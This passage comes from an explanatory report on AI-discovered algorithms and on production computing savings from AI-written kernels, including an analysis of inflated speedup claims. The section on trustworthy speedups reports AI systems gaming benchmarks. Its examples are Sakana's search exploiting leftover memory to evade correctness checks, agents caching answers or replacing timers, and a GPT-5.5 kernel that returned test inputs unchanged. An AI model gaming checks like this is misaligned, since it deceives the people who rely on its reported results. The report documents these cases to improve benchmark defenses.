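| 2025 | 2.371339 | 4% |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.15% |
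| September 2026 | 2.258 | 2.8 times |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 7% |

The August bound is from Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Finding a better bound with the laser method means choosing the best values for a long list of numbers. Dupont and colleagues lengthened the list from about 25,000 numbers to 7 million and wrote a new program to search for good values. Their program lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the program, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the laser-method bound by another 0.000018.

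By then, OpenAI's AI had found a different approach that reached 2.25, or 9/4. The original proof showed that a suitable algorithm exists without constructing one. By the end of October, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) had provided an explicit scheme that a program can apply recursively to blocks, as with Strassen's. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives one. A programmer would need an explicit scheme first, but nobody seems to have worked out how large the matrices must be for either scheme to beat Strassen's algorithm.

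On November 24, OpenAI published a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, so nobody can lower the exponent further. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) was more shocked by this proof than by the faster algorithm. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2, and Aaronson had thought that proving ω greater than 2 might be almost as hard as settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in the field.

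The proof also limits what an algorithm can do at ordinary sizes. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the limit applies to all matrix sizes from n = 2 upward. However many additions an algorithm uses, its multiplications and divisions must total at least half of n^(9/4). For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million. Strassen's algorithm takes about 170 billion if its recursion continues down to single entries, so no algorithm can reduce that number by more than a factor of about 340. An algorithm that took exactly n^(9/4) multiplications would reduce it by a factor of about 170.

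A real chip couldn't speed up by nearly that much, because it still has to move the data. At its full rated speed, an Nvidia H100 would need about 2 milliseconds to multiply two such matrices of 16-bit numbers with the school method. Reading both matrices from memory and writing the answer takes about 0.18 milliseconds, so even an algorithm with no arithmetic would be only about 11 times as fast as the school method.

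An 11-fold speedup would still make AI much cheaper, but nothing suggests that the new schemes can come close. They would have to avoid most of the arithmetic without adding much data movement, which is already hard to do on an H100 with Strassen's much simpler scheme. The lower bound doesn't rule out other ways to speed up matrix multiplication, such as using less precise numbers, accepting approximate answers or building faster chips.

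### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform also splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Phones, audio software and MRI scanners use the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965. The FFT takes about N log N operations for N samples.

OpenAI's first improvement, released in October, reduced the power of log N from 1 to 1 − 10^−13. In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) wrote that it had no practical value "for now", but that the improvement might grow. By October 11, Big O Speedrun listed a reduction of about 0.001 in the exponent, ten billion times OpenAI's first. On November 24, OpenAI published a method that takes about N√(log N) operations and proved that no method can use far fewer.

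For a million samples, log₂N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, concludes that even a perfect version could save a factor of only four or five at that size, before constants. OpenAI's paper doesn't give the constant factor for the new method. But if it is r times the FFT's, the new method needs fewer operations when

r × √(log₂N) < log₂N, or N > 2^(r²).

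The crossover size is only 512 samples if r is 3, but about 34 million if r is 5 and about 10^30 if r is 10. To be useful, the new method would have to be nearly as simple as the FFT. That seems unlikely, because the method processes many signals together, predicts most of the results with a polynomial, and repairs the entries where the prediction fails.

These figures also assume that running time depends only on the number of operations. In practice, FFT programs spend most of their time moving data, which OpenAI's count doesn't include.

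### Linear programming

The existing polynomial-time methods for linear programs take more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. In a factory-planning problem, for example, writing a cost as 3.14159 instead of 3 could increase the limit on the number of steps. Researchers had long wondered whether there was a method whose limit depended only on the number of variables and constraints. OpenAI's AI found such a method, called a strongly polynomial algorithm, in November. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists it among several major advances that month.

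No maker of commercial solvers appears to have said whether it will use the algorithm. These companies have little reason to hurry, because their programs usually store every number in 64 bits, which keeps the numbers short. A replacement would also have to run faster than interior-point methods.

OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that a reasonably short path along the edges always connects any two corners of the many-dimensional shapes the simplex method searches. Because the conjecture is false, a simplex method that visits only exact corners can't always finish in polynomial time.

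In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts expects the counterexample to the conjecture to have little practical effect. The smallest counterexample has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI model Huiberts asked. Real simplex programs also use tricks that the conjecture doesn't cover, such as changing the constraints very slightly. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that the simplex method runs in polynomial time with such changes. Together with the counterexample, that proof shows that a trick programmers already used helps in the worst case.

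### Will later versions be more useful?

Recht sees the 3-SAT result as a symptom of a wider problem in computer science. The field usually calls an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, even if it takes n^1000 steps. In Recht's view, theorists spent decades on puzzles about growth rates and lost touch with real computing. OpenAI's algorithm is an extreme case, because on any formula anyone could write down, it does the exhaustive search that theorists set out to avoid.

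Recht gives a much larger threshold than Szeider, 10^(10^25) variables, and got that number from ChatGPT. Szeider's figures are more reliable because they come from exact calculations with the paper's own parameters. The difference doesn't affect Recht's argument, because both thresholds are far beyond any possible input.

Defenders of such results reply that the first version of an idea is usually the worst and that other researchers then simplify it. That has happened quickly in 2026. The saving in the exponent for integer multiplication grew from 10^−55 to 0.0016 in under a week. For 3-SAT, the version in the appendix of OpenAI's own paper lowered the threshold from a number with 3 billion digits to one with 39,457 digits.

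Another example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps. An AI-assisted paper in October reduced this to n^1.9992, and within days Big O Speedrun listed n^1.962. Ignoring constant factors, the first algorithm would take about 1 percent fewer steps than the standard method on a list of a million numbers, and the second about 41 percent fewer.

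But these improvements were to growth rates, proofs and theoretical thresholds. None seems to have brought a crossover point down to a practical size, and nobody has reported a program that runs faster than the usual one. The reply is right that new ideas can improve quickly, but for now these algorithms are no use in running programs, as Recht argues.

For two of the problems, the lower bounds also limit how much future simplifications can help. A simpler Fourier transform could save at most a small factor at ordinary sizes. Matrix multiplication could in theory improve more, but the chip's memory limits the gain.

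### Breaking encryption

Cryptography is the most likely exception, because a faster way to break a code can be useful even if it is expensive to run. A government might spend millions of dollars to read one important message.

In November, Anthropic published an AI-found quantum algorithm for problems behind a new kind of encryption based on structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and breaking the encryption means solving a hard geometric problem on that grid. The structure makes the encryption faster and more compact. Standards bodies chose this encryption to resist future quantum computers. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use it, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

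The best attacks known before took a number of steps exponential in n, the size of each structured part of the lattice. Anthropic's attack takes n^O(log n) steps, which grows much more slowly. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that the constants still seem to make the attack impractical, even for someone with a large quantum computer.

The O in that exponent hides a constant that can greatly increase the number of operations. The main encryption standard uses n = 256, for which log₂n is 8. If the constant were 1, the attack would take about 256⁸, or 2^64, operations. A group of cryptographers used AI models to help estimate the actual number for CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that breaking even the smallest version of the standard would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. A constant of about 16 would be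 enough to turn 2^64 into more than 2^1000.

Anthropic's attack is therefore much slower than the attacks cryptographers already knew, and those are impractical too. The standard's stronger versions also add more parts while keeping n at 256, so the better growth rate in n doesn't directly apply to them. Ryan's advice to companies that already use the standards is to do nothing for now. CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level that each application can support, because someone will probably improve the attack.

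One AI-found result has already helped produce another in this area. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's 3-SAT refutation and run on ordinary computers. Their running time is only slightly better than exponential, but they appeared within about a month of the refutation.

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced findings that may be more practical. Each company said it had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't estimate what an attack would require. Both said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery and said it concerned algorithms now in use.

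Both companies also brought forward their own switch to newer encryption to the first half of 2027. None of the other results in this section seems to have led a company to change its systems so soon. But a better attack on encryption doesn't make AI cheaper to train or run, so even a practical one would do little to help AI improve itself.

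## How much computing has automated algorithm search saved in production?

Searches that score candidate algorithms on running time have done better in practice than the record-breaking algorithms of 2026. Google, Meta and OpenAI all use AI-written code that makes their systems cheaper to run. Google's two best-documented savings were 1 percent or less, but they apply to very large jobs. In 2026, Meta and OpenAI reported savings of 20 percent or more, mostly on single models or services. Nobody has published a total, and many of the reports omit how good the old code was.

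### How AlphaEvolve improved Google's job scheduling

A system called Borg assigns each incoming job in Google's data centers to a machine. Every job needs processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, it can't accept another job, so the idle processors are stranded. Better assignments strand less capacity, so the same machines can run more jobs.

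The engineers gave AlphaEvolve Borg's existing scoring rule and a data center simulator that tested each new rule by replaying historical records of jobs and machines. They then tried the best rule on recent workloads that were not used in the search. It beat the existing rule, so Google introduced it everywhere and measured the effect again. Novikov and colleagues report that the real savings matched the simulator's prediction.

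The new rule is one line of arithmetic. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favors the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 if c and m are equal and to more if they differ, so the rule prefers machines where the job would use up processors and memory evenly.

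Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5, and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, c is still 0.5 but m is 0.125, and the score falls to −4.875. Borg would choose the first machine, because the job would leave the second with plenty of memory and few processors to use it.

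The rule was fairly safe to deploy because Borg only ranks machines it has already found suitable. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it.

The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of all Google's computing resources worldwide, not just those used for AI, compared with the rule Borg used before. The new rule doesn't make any single job run faster. It had been running for more than a year when Novikov and colleagues announced it in May 2025.

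### Amdahl's law and the Gemini kernel

AlphaEvolve also searched for a better rule for choosing block sizes in the Gemini kernel. Engineers had written the existing rule by hand. The best sizes depend on the chip and the shape of the matrices, so the engineers gave AlphaEvolve half of the matrix shapes from real users and held back the other half to test the new rule. The block sizes affect only how the kernel divides up the work, so the search couldn't make the underlying calculation incorrect.

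The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster than the experts' rule did, and Amdahl's law connects that figure to the 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time. Let p be the share of a job's running time that one step takes, and suppose a new algorithm makes that step s times as fast. The step now takes p/s, while everything else still takes 1 − p. The saving on the whole job is therefore

p × (1 − 1/s).

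Google didn't publish the kernel's share of training time, but the formula gives an estimate. If 23 percent faster means 1.23 times as fast, the kernel takes 81.3 percent of its former time (1 ÷ 1.23), a saving of 18.7 percent. That saving cut total training time by 1 percent, so the kernel must have taken up about 5.3 percent of the total (1 ÷ 0.187), and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. If 23 percent faster instead means 23 percent less time, the kernel's share was about 4.3 percent.

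These estimates are rough because Google may have rounded the 1 percent. Any saving between 0.5 and 1.5 percent would round to 1, which puts the kernel's share between 2.7 and 8 percent on the first reading. The 23 percent is also an average, so the kernel's share was larger if the matrix shapes that take the most time improved less than the others.

A share of 5 percent is plausible even though matrix multiplication dominates training. This was only one of the kernels that Google uses for Gemini, and others presumably do most of the multiplication.

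Repeating the improvement would save less each time. After the first speedup, the kernel takes about 4.4 percent of the shorter training run, so speeding it up by a factor of 1.23 again would save only 0.8 percent of that run.

### A chip circuit and an attention kernel

The savings from Google's other two 2025 results are harder to estimate. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip. Chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the area or power saved, and they note that software used later in the design process independently found the same simplification, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

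AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a method for comparing the tokens in a sequence without storing the full table of comparisons in the chip's main memory. AlphaEvolve edited the low-level code that a compiler had generated for one transformer that Google runs on GPUs. The attention kernel became up to 32.5 percent faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs became 15 percent faster. Human experts checked the final version, but Novikov and colleagues don't report deploying it, and they describe using AlphaEvolve in compilers as a possibility.

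They also don't say how much faster the whole model ran. If the attention kernel took 20 percent of the model's running time, making it 1.325 times as fast would cut the total by about 5 percent.

### Google's results from 2026

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published an update that lists many more uses of AlphaEvolve but gives less detail about each. Google now uses the system regularly to help design TPUs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says that one "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit went directly into the next generation of chips. The update gives no figures for the area, power or time the circuit saves.

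AlphaEvolve also found better cache replacement rules in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. A cache is a small, fast store of data, and the replacement rule determines which data to discard when the cache is full. The update gives the engineering time saved, but not how much faster any program ran or whether Google deployed the rules.

AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification in Spanner, Google's database, by 20 percent. Write amplification is the amount of data the database writes divided by the amount users asked it to store. Spanner writes new data in batches and later merges them, which rewrites some of the same data. If it used to write ten bytes for every byte of new data, it would now write eight. The saving on the whole service is probably smaller than 20 percent, because a database also has to read data and answer queries. The update doesn't give the original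 ratio or the overall saving.

New compiler strategies based on AlphaEvolve's work also made software take up nearly 9 percent less storage, but this doesn't show the programs run faster.

Some of Google's customers report much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug and materials research, trained and ran its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. The update doesn't describe how well tuned either company's original code was. Klarna's model also became more accurate, so AlphaEvolve probably changed the model or its training method as well as making the same calculations faster.

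The trucking and warehouse company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4 percent over routes that people had already optimized heavily. This saves travel, not computing. It cuts more than 15,000 kilometers a year, so the original routes added up to roughly 144,000 kilometers. A long-haul truck can cover that distance in a year or two, which suggests that the result applies to a small part of the business.

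Another result in the update comes from simulations, according to Kohli and Vahdat in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*. AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that plans how to run a power grid, raising the share of problems for which the network found a workable plan from 14 percent to more than 88 percent. This could reduce the computing needed to repair bad plans.

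### AI-written kernels at Meta

Meta's system for writing kernels runs a similar search. An engineer specifies an operation, a chip and a speed target. An AI then writes hundreds of versions, and the system times each one and checks that its output matches a trusted version's output bit for bit. The system also gives the AI the reason a version was slow, such as waiting for memory.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports two gains on whole models. An ads model called Andromeda handled over 60 percent more requests on the same Nvidia chips, even though the old version already used an optimizing compiler and the chip makers' libraries. At 1.6 times as many requests, each one needs 37.5 percent less computing. Another ads model trained over 25 percent faster on Meta's own chips, which cuts training time by 20 percent.

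By Amdahl's law, the parts of Andromeda that became faster must have taken up at least 37.5 percent of its running time, compared with about 5 percent for the Gemini kernel. Ads models offer more room for improvement because they use many unusual operations that standard libraries don't cover. The system's technical paper, *KernelEvolve* (2025), counts more than 200 operations just for preparing the data.

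A missing kernel can be a bigger problem than a slow one. If an operation has no kernel for an AI chip, Meta may have to run it on separate servers and send the results over the network. In one system, this added 10 to 20 milliseconds to requests that had to finish in under 100. Writing the missing kernel removes that delay and the need for the extra servers, even if the operation involves little arithmetic.

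The technical paper also reports speedups of up to 17 times over standard code in PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library. Those speedups apply to parts of a workload, and both gains on whole models are much smaller. These results can't be extended to the rest of the company, because Meta's ads system alone uses more than 1,500 models.

Meta (2026) gives a larger figure for its general efficiency program, which has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power. AI agents in the program investigate wasted computing and write fixes, which engineers review before deployment. An investigation that used to take about ten hours now takes about 30 minutes. But people were already finding savings this way before Meta introduced the agents, and Meta doesn't say how much of the power was saved by AI.

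### A model that reduced its own running costs

The result most relevant to self-improvement comes from OpenAI, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, to make the model itself cheaper to run. According to *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), Sol rewrote OpenAI's production kernels and found calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. OpenAI says the kernel work reduced the end-to-end cost of serving its models by 20 percent.

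That is a much larger percentage than the 1 percent AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training, although it applies to running models, not training them. OpenAI doesn't describe the baseline code or the period over which costs fell. If earlier kernels for GPT-5.6 were unfinished, some of the saving may have come from work that engineers would soon have done anyway.

Sol also improved speculative decoding, a way to generate text faster. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, that pass yields several tokens instead of one. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model, restarting or adjusting training when something went wrong. The efficiency of token generation rose by more than 15 percent. If that means 15 percent more tokens from the same hardware, each token takes about 13 percent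 less computing.

Smaller companies have reported similar work. Baseten's *Agentic kernels in production* gives results for three models the company serves. AI-written kernels reduced the total time per request by 42.3 percent on the image generator Qwen-Image and by 15.2 percent on another, FLUX.2. On the language model MiniMax M3, they increased the number of tokens per second by only 5.5 percent, possibly because engineers have put more effort into speeding up language models than image generators.

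### Gains against well-tuned code

A test at Nvidia shows how much the starting point matters. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent seven days to improve an attention kernel for Nvidia's B200 chip. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and could read chip manuals and the code of existing kernels. It explored more than 500 approaches and produced 40 successive versions.

The best version was up to 3.5 percent faster than Nvidia's own library and up to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4, an open-source kernel. Experts had spent months tuning both. In some settings the gain over Nvidia's library was only 0.4 percent, or too small to distinguish from measurement noise. On a less common type of attention, the same method produced a kernel up to 4.1 times as fast as the existing one. These are all benchmark results for single operations, so they don't show how much a running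 service would save.

Automated search can also save engineers' time without making any existing program faster. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model took about three days to get prompt processing working for one AI model on an AMD chip, compared with up to 12 months for earlier work of this kind. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude "ported or wrote almost 100% of the kernels."

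A kernel that works isn't necessarily fast, so producing one doesn't count as a computing saving. It could still lower costs by making it easier to switch to the cheapest chips. Anthropic has announced that it will deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Can AMD Break the CUDA Moat*.

### Savings on one part and on the whole job

The table converts the main results into reductions in time, computing or cost. In these conversions, "23 percent faster" means 1.23 times as fast, and similar figures follow the same rule.

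| Result | Saving on the improved part | Saving on the whole job | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, job scheduling | Not applicable | 0.7% of all computing | Deployed |
| Google, Gemini kernel | 19% | 1% of training time | Deployed |
| Google, FlashAttention kernel | Up to 25% | Not reported | Test |
| Google, Spanner | 20% less write amplification | Not reported | Reported as in use, original ratio not stated |
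| Klarna, transformer | Not reported | 50% of training time | Customer result, baseline not stated |
| Meta, Andromeda | Not reported | 38% of computing per request | Deployed |
| Meta, ads model on its own chips | Not reported | 20% of training time | Deployed |
| OpenAI, kernels | Not reported | 20% of serving cost | Deployed, baseline not stated |
| Baseten, three models | Not reported | 42%, 15% and 5% of running time | Deployed |
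| Nvidia, attention kernel | Up to 3% | Not applicable | Benchmark |

Only the Gemini kernel has a figure in both columns, and its 19 percent saving on one part of the job saved 1 percent of the whole job. But the median of the nine whole-job savings is 20 percent, about as large as the typical saving on a single part. That median probably overstates what a company should expect, because companies tend to publish their best results and most of the large savings apply to one model, while Google's 0.7 percent applies to everything the company runs.

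The larger savings are consistent with Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up any one part of a job. If a search made every part 1.23 times as fast, the whole job would take 19 percent less time, close to the saving OpenAI reports. Human experts rarely have time to tune every part. The KernelEvolve paper estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write one kernel for each type of chip, and Meta needs thousands of kernels. An AI that does the same work in hours can also improve kernels that were never worth an expert's time.

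The figures from Google, Meta and OpenAI don't subtract the computing used by the searches. That matters little for a kernel that runs on thousands of chips, but a search could use more computing than it saves if the company rarely runs the kernel. The savings also don't last indefinitely. New generations of chips arrive every 12 to 18 months, according to the KernelEvolve paper, and kernels tuned for the old chips then need to be redesigned.

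## When can a reported speedup be trusted?

A speedup is the old program's running time divided by the new program's. The figure misleads if the old program was needlessly slow, if the new one skips some of the work, or if someone reported only the luckiest timing. Errors like these have inflated many published results for AI-written kernels, and in the best-known case a company had to withdraw claimed speedups of up to 100 times. Careful tests in late 2026 still show real gains. On one set of 26 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote kernels that ran about 48 times as fast as plain PyTorch code, but only 15 percent faster than kernels by human experts.

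### KernelBench and the Sakana case

Many published speedups come from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025), a set of 250 tasks. In each task, an AI is given a working PyTorch program and must write a faster one with the same output. The programs are 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete AI models. The test runs both programs on random inputs, compares their outputs and times them. The score is the percentage of tasks on which the AI's program is correct and more than p times as fast as the original, where the user chooses p.

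In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system translated KernelBench's programs into CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips, and searched for faster versions. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over plain PyTorch, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. It reported speedups of 381 and 147 times for two individual operations, but the median over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times.

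Outsiders tried the system within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle bug in the code. He said that getting "wildly different results" from two runs of the benchmark should have made Sakana stop and think.

Sakana apologized the same week. Its search had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common trick of this kind. The test first runs the original program, whose answer stays in the chip's memory. The AI's program then requests memory for its own answer, receives the same block, computes nothing, and returns the correct answer already there. A few days before Sakana's announcement, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had reported in *Measuring Automated Kernel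 Engineering* (2025) that it removed a suspiciously fast result that probably came from this trick.

Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report quotes Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, as expecting the real gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues tested a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the programs they discarded had shown fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

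Sakana had also released about 30,000 of its original kernels, and other researchers now screen them before use. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) start with the fastest kernel for each task. If it games the test or merely calls PyTorch, they reject it and try the next fastest.

### Programs that exploit the test

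An automated search keeps a fake 50x speedup and builds on it, rather than on a real 1.3x speedup, because the fake one scores higher. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes this as a central failure mode of systems that repeatedly optimize code.

When Nvidia researchers built their own benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench*, they flagged 14.5 percent of their AI agents' submissions for cheating (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026). Some programs saved the answer during the correctness check and returned a copy during the timed run. Others moved the work to a part of the chip's queue that the timer didn't cover, or replaced the timer itself. The benchmark now uses fresh copies of the inputs for every run, shifts them to new memory addresses and checks that the timer is intact. An AI judge also reads each program before it runs.

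A reported speedup can also be false because the benchmark tests too few kinds of input. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench tested it only on numbers between 0 and 1, for which the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the size of the test input and returned that input unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found this kernel while preparing *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a stricter version of the benchmark from Meta and Stanford. They now also run every kernel on negative numbers, numbers three times as large and numbers a hundredth of the size.

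Some of KernelBench's original tasks had answers that didn't depend on the input. One took the average of a softmax, which turns n numbers into shares that add up to 1. The average share is always 1/n, so a program can return that without reading the numbers. METR removed 45 tasks for flaws like this, and the benchmark's developers later repaired or replaced many of them.

They also made the inputs larger. Dozens of tasks had finished in a few millionths of a second, and much of that time went into starting the kernel. The ReLU task, for example, now takes 7 milliseconds instead of 0.013. After this change, the startup Gimlet Labs reran the experiments in *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels* and now reports a speedup of 1.22 times.

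A mathematical proof of correctness would rule out wrong answers on any input. At PLDI 2026, a programming-languages conference, researchers presented kernels proved correct for all 100 of KernelBench's single operations, written almost entirely by AI agents. Such a proof doesn't show that a kernel is fast, so someone still has to time it properly.

### Weak baselines and lower precision

The largest error that Zhang and colleagues found was in the baseline. Nvidia's data-center chips since the A100 can multiply 32-bit numbers in a mode called TF32, which keeps about three significant digits instead of seven and can be up to eight times as fast. PyTorch uses TF32 for ordinary matrix multiplication only if the programmer turns on a setting, which KernelBench had left off. An AI could therefore get a large "speedup" by turning TF32 on and calling Nvidia's existing library.

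The table shows GPT-5.5's average speedup before and after Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for the baseline and added their stricter tests. The averages are geometric means, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out.

| Tasks | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| Sequences of operations | 1.67 | 0.85 |
| All tasks | 1.43 | 0.88 |

On the sequences, the new baseline alone lowered the speedup to 0.88, which means the AI's kernels took about 14 percent longer than PyTorch. The stricter tests made little further difference. None of the seven models in the study beat PyTorch on average.

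The models were at a disadvantage because they could not run each kernel and learn from the result. Agents that can test and revise their code do better. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports an average speedup of 1.56 times on the single operations, against a harder baseline in which PyTorch first compiles and optimizes its own code.

Lower precision can be a legitimate way to speed up a program if the user doesn't need the extra digits, as is often true in AI, but the old program should then use lower precision too. When Zhang and colleagues used 16-bit numbers for both programs, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch on the sequences. That gain came largely from merging operations.

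The test also has to allow only small errors in the output. KernelBench originally allowed errors of up to 0.01, and on some tasks every correct output was between −0.01 and 0.01, so a program that returned only zeros would have passed. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes tests on KernelBench with an error limit of 0.0001.

### The fastest of many timings

A search can report a speedup even when every program is honest and equally fast. Suppose it produces 1,000 programs that all take exactly 100 milliseconds, and the test times each one once. The timings have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percent, so about two thirds of them fall between 98 and 102 milliseconds. Among 1,000 draws from a bell curve, the lowest is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the middle. The best program therefore appears to take

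100 × (1 − 3.24 × 0.02) ≈ 93.5 milliseconds,

which looks like a speedup of 7 percent. The illusion grows with the number of programs and shrinks if the test averages many timings of each:

| Programs tested | Apparent time saved by the best, one timing each | Average of 100 timings each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The easiest remedy is to time the winner again. The luck in the original timing doesn't carry over, so a new timing will be 100 milliseconds on average, and the mean of 100 new timings will almost always be between 99.4 and 100.6. This mean must exclude the original timing, because averaging the original with even nine new ones would still give about 99.4 milliseconds, falsely suggesting a small speedup.

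Lucky timings can also mislead the search. If the system times a 100-millisecond program at 93.5 milliseconds and records that as the time to beat, a program that really takes 97 milliseconds will beat it in fewer than 4 percent of single timings. The search would usually throw away this real 3 percent improvement.

Timing programs again removes only random errors. If a chip slows down when it is hot, or its cache still holds data from the last run, the same program can get an unfair advantage every time. Lin and colleagues therefore fix the chip's clock speed and clear the cache before each timed run. They do three rounds of 50 runs each.

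### One chip and one matrix shape

A kernel can be much faster at the size it was tuned for and no better at others. One kernel in METR's study, which finds the position of the smallest number in each column of a table, ran 2.19 times as fast as the original, but OpenAI's o1 had designed it for tables with 256 rows, the only size tested. *Surprisingly fast AI generated kernels we didn't mean to publish yet*, 4o4 AI's summary of work at Stanford, also reports results from fixed sizes and one graphics chip, Nvidia's L40S.

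Zhang and colleagues consider it legitimate to tune a kernel to one input size, and it often is for a company that runs the same model all day. Comparing such a kernel with a general library can still mislead, because the library has to handle any size. The choice of chip matters just as much, as in FalconGEMM's tests on the H20, which is unusually well suited to Strassen's algorithm. SOL-ExecBench makes overfitting harder by timing most programs on about 16 input sizes, although it uses only one type of chip.

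### Checking a claim against the chip's limits

Anyone can check whether a claimed running time is physically possible. A kernel can't finish before the chip has done the arithmetic and moved the data. KernelBench's developers give the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and the data movement at least 0.029, so a reported time below 0.138 milliseconds needs an explanation. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found submissions with impossible scores of this kind in public programming contests (*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*).

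SOL-ExecBench turns the limit into a score. If T is the new kernel's time, B the baseline's and L the limit, the score is

(B − L) ÷ [(T − L) + (B − L)].

The score is 0.5 for a kernel that only matches the baseline and 1 for one that reaches the limit, which is the shortest time the chip allows. With a limit of 50 milliseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. Lin and colleagues' own agents had a median score of 0.732, which means closing about 63 percent of the gap between the baseline and the limit. Their speedups over PyTorch had almost no correlation with how close they came to the limit. A kernel could be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times as long as the limit.

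However, the limit assumes a particular number of operations, which a better algorithm can reduce. One level of Strassen's algorithm would lower the arithmetic limit in the H100 example to 0.121 milliseconds. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *D2K-Bench* with Muon, a method for training AI models that repeatedly multiplies a large rectangular matrix. A mathematically equivalent version does most of the steps on a smaller square matrix and needs only four products involving the large one instead of ten. Some AI-written kernels that used such shortcuts beat the supposed limit and received scores that were above 1 or even negative. A time below the limit is therefore a reason to read the code, which will occasionally contain a better algorithm.

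### METR's measurement in 2025

METR wanted to know how much kernel engineering AI could do, since faster kernels make AI research cheaper. It used the KernelBench tasks that passed its filters and added 14 harder ones based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3. Its agent made up to 300 attempts per task, each building on one of the better earlier attempts.

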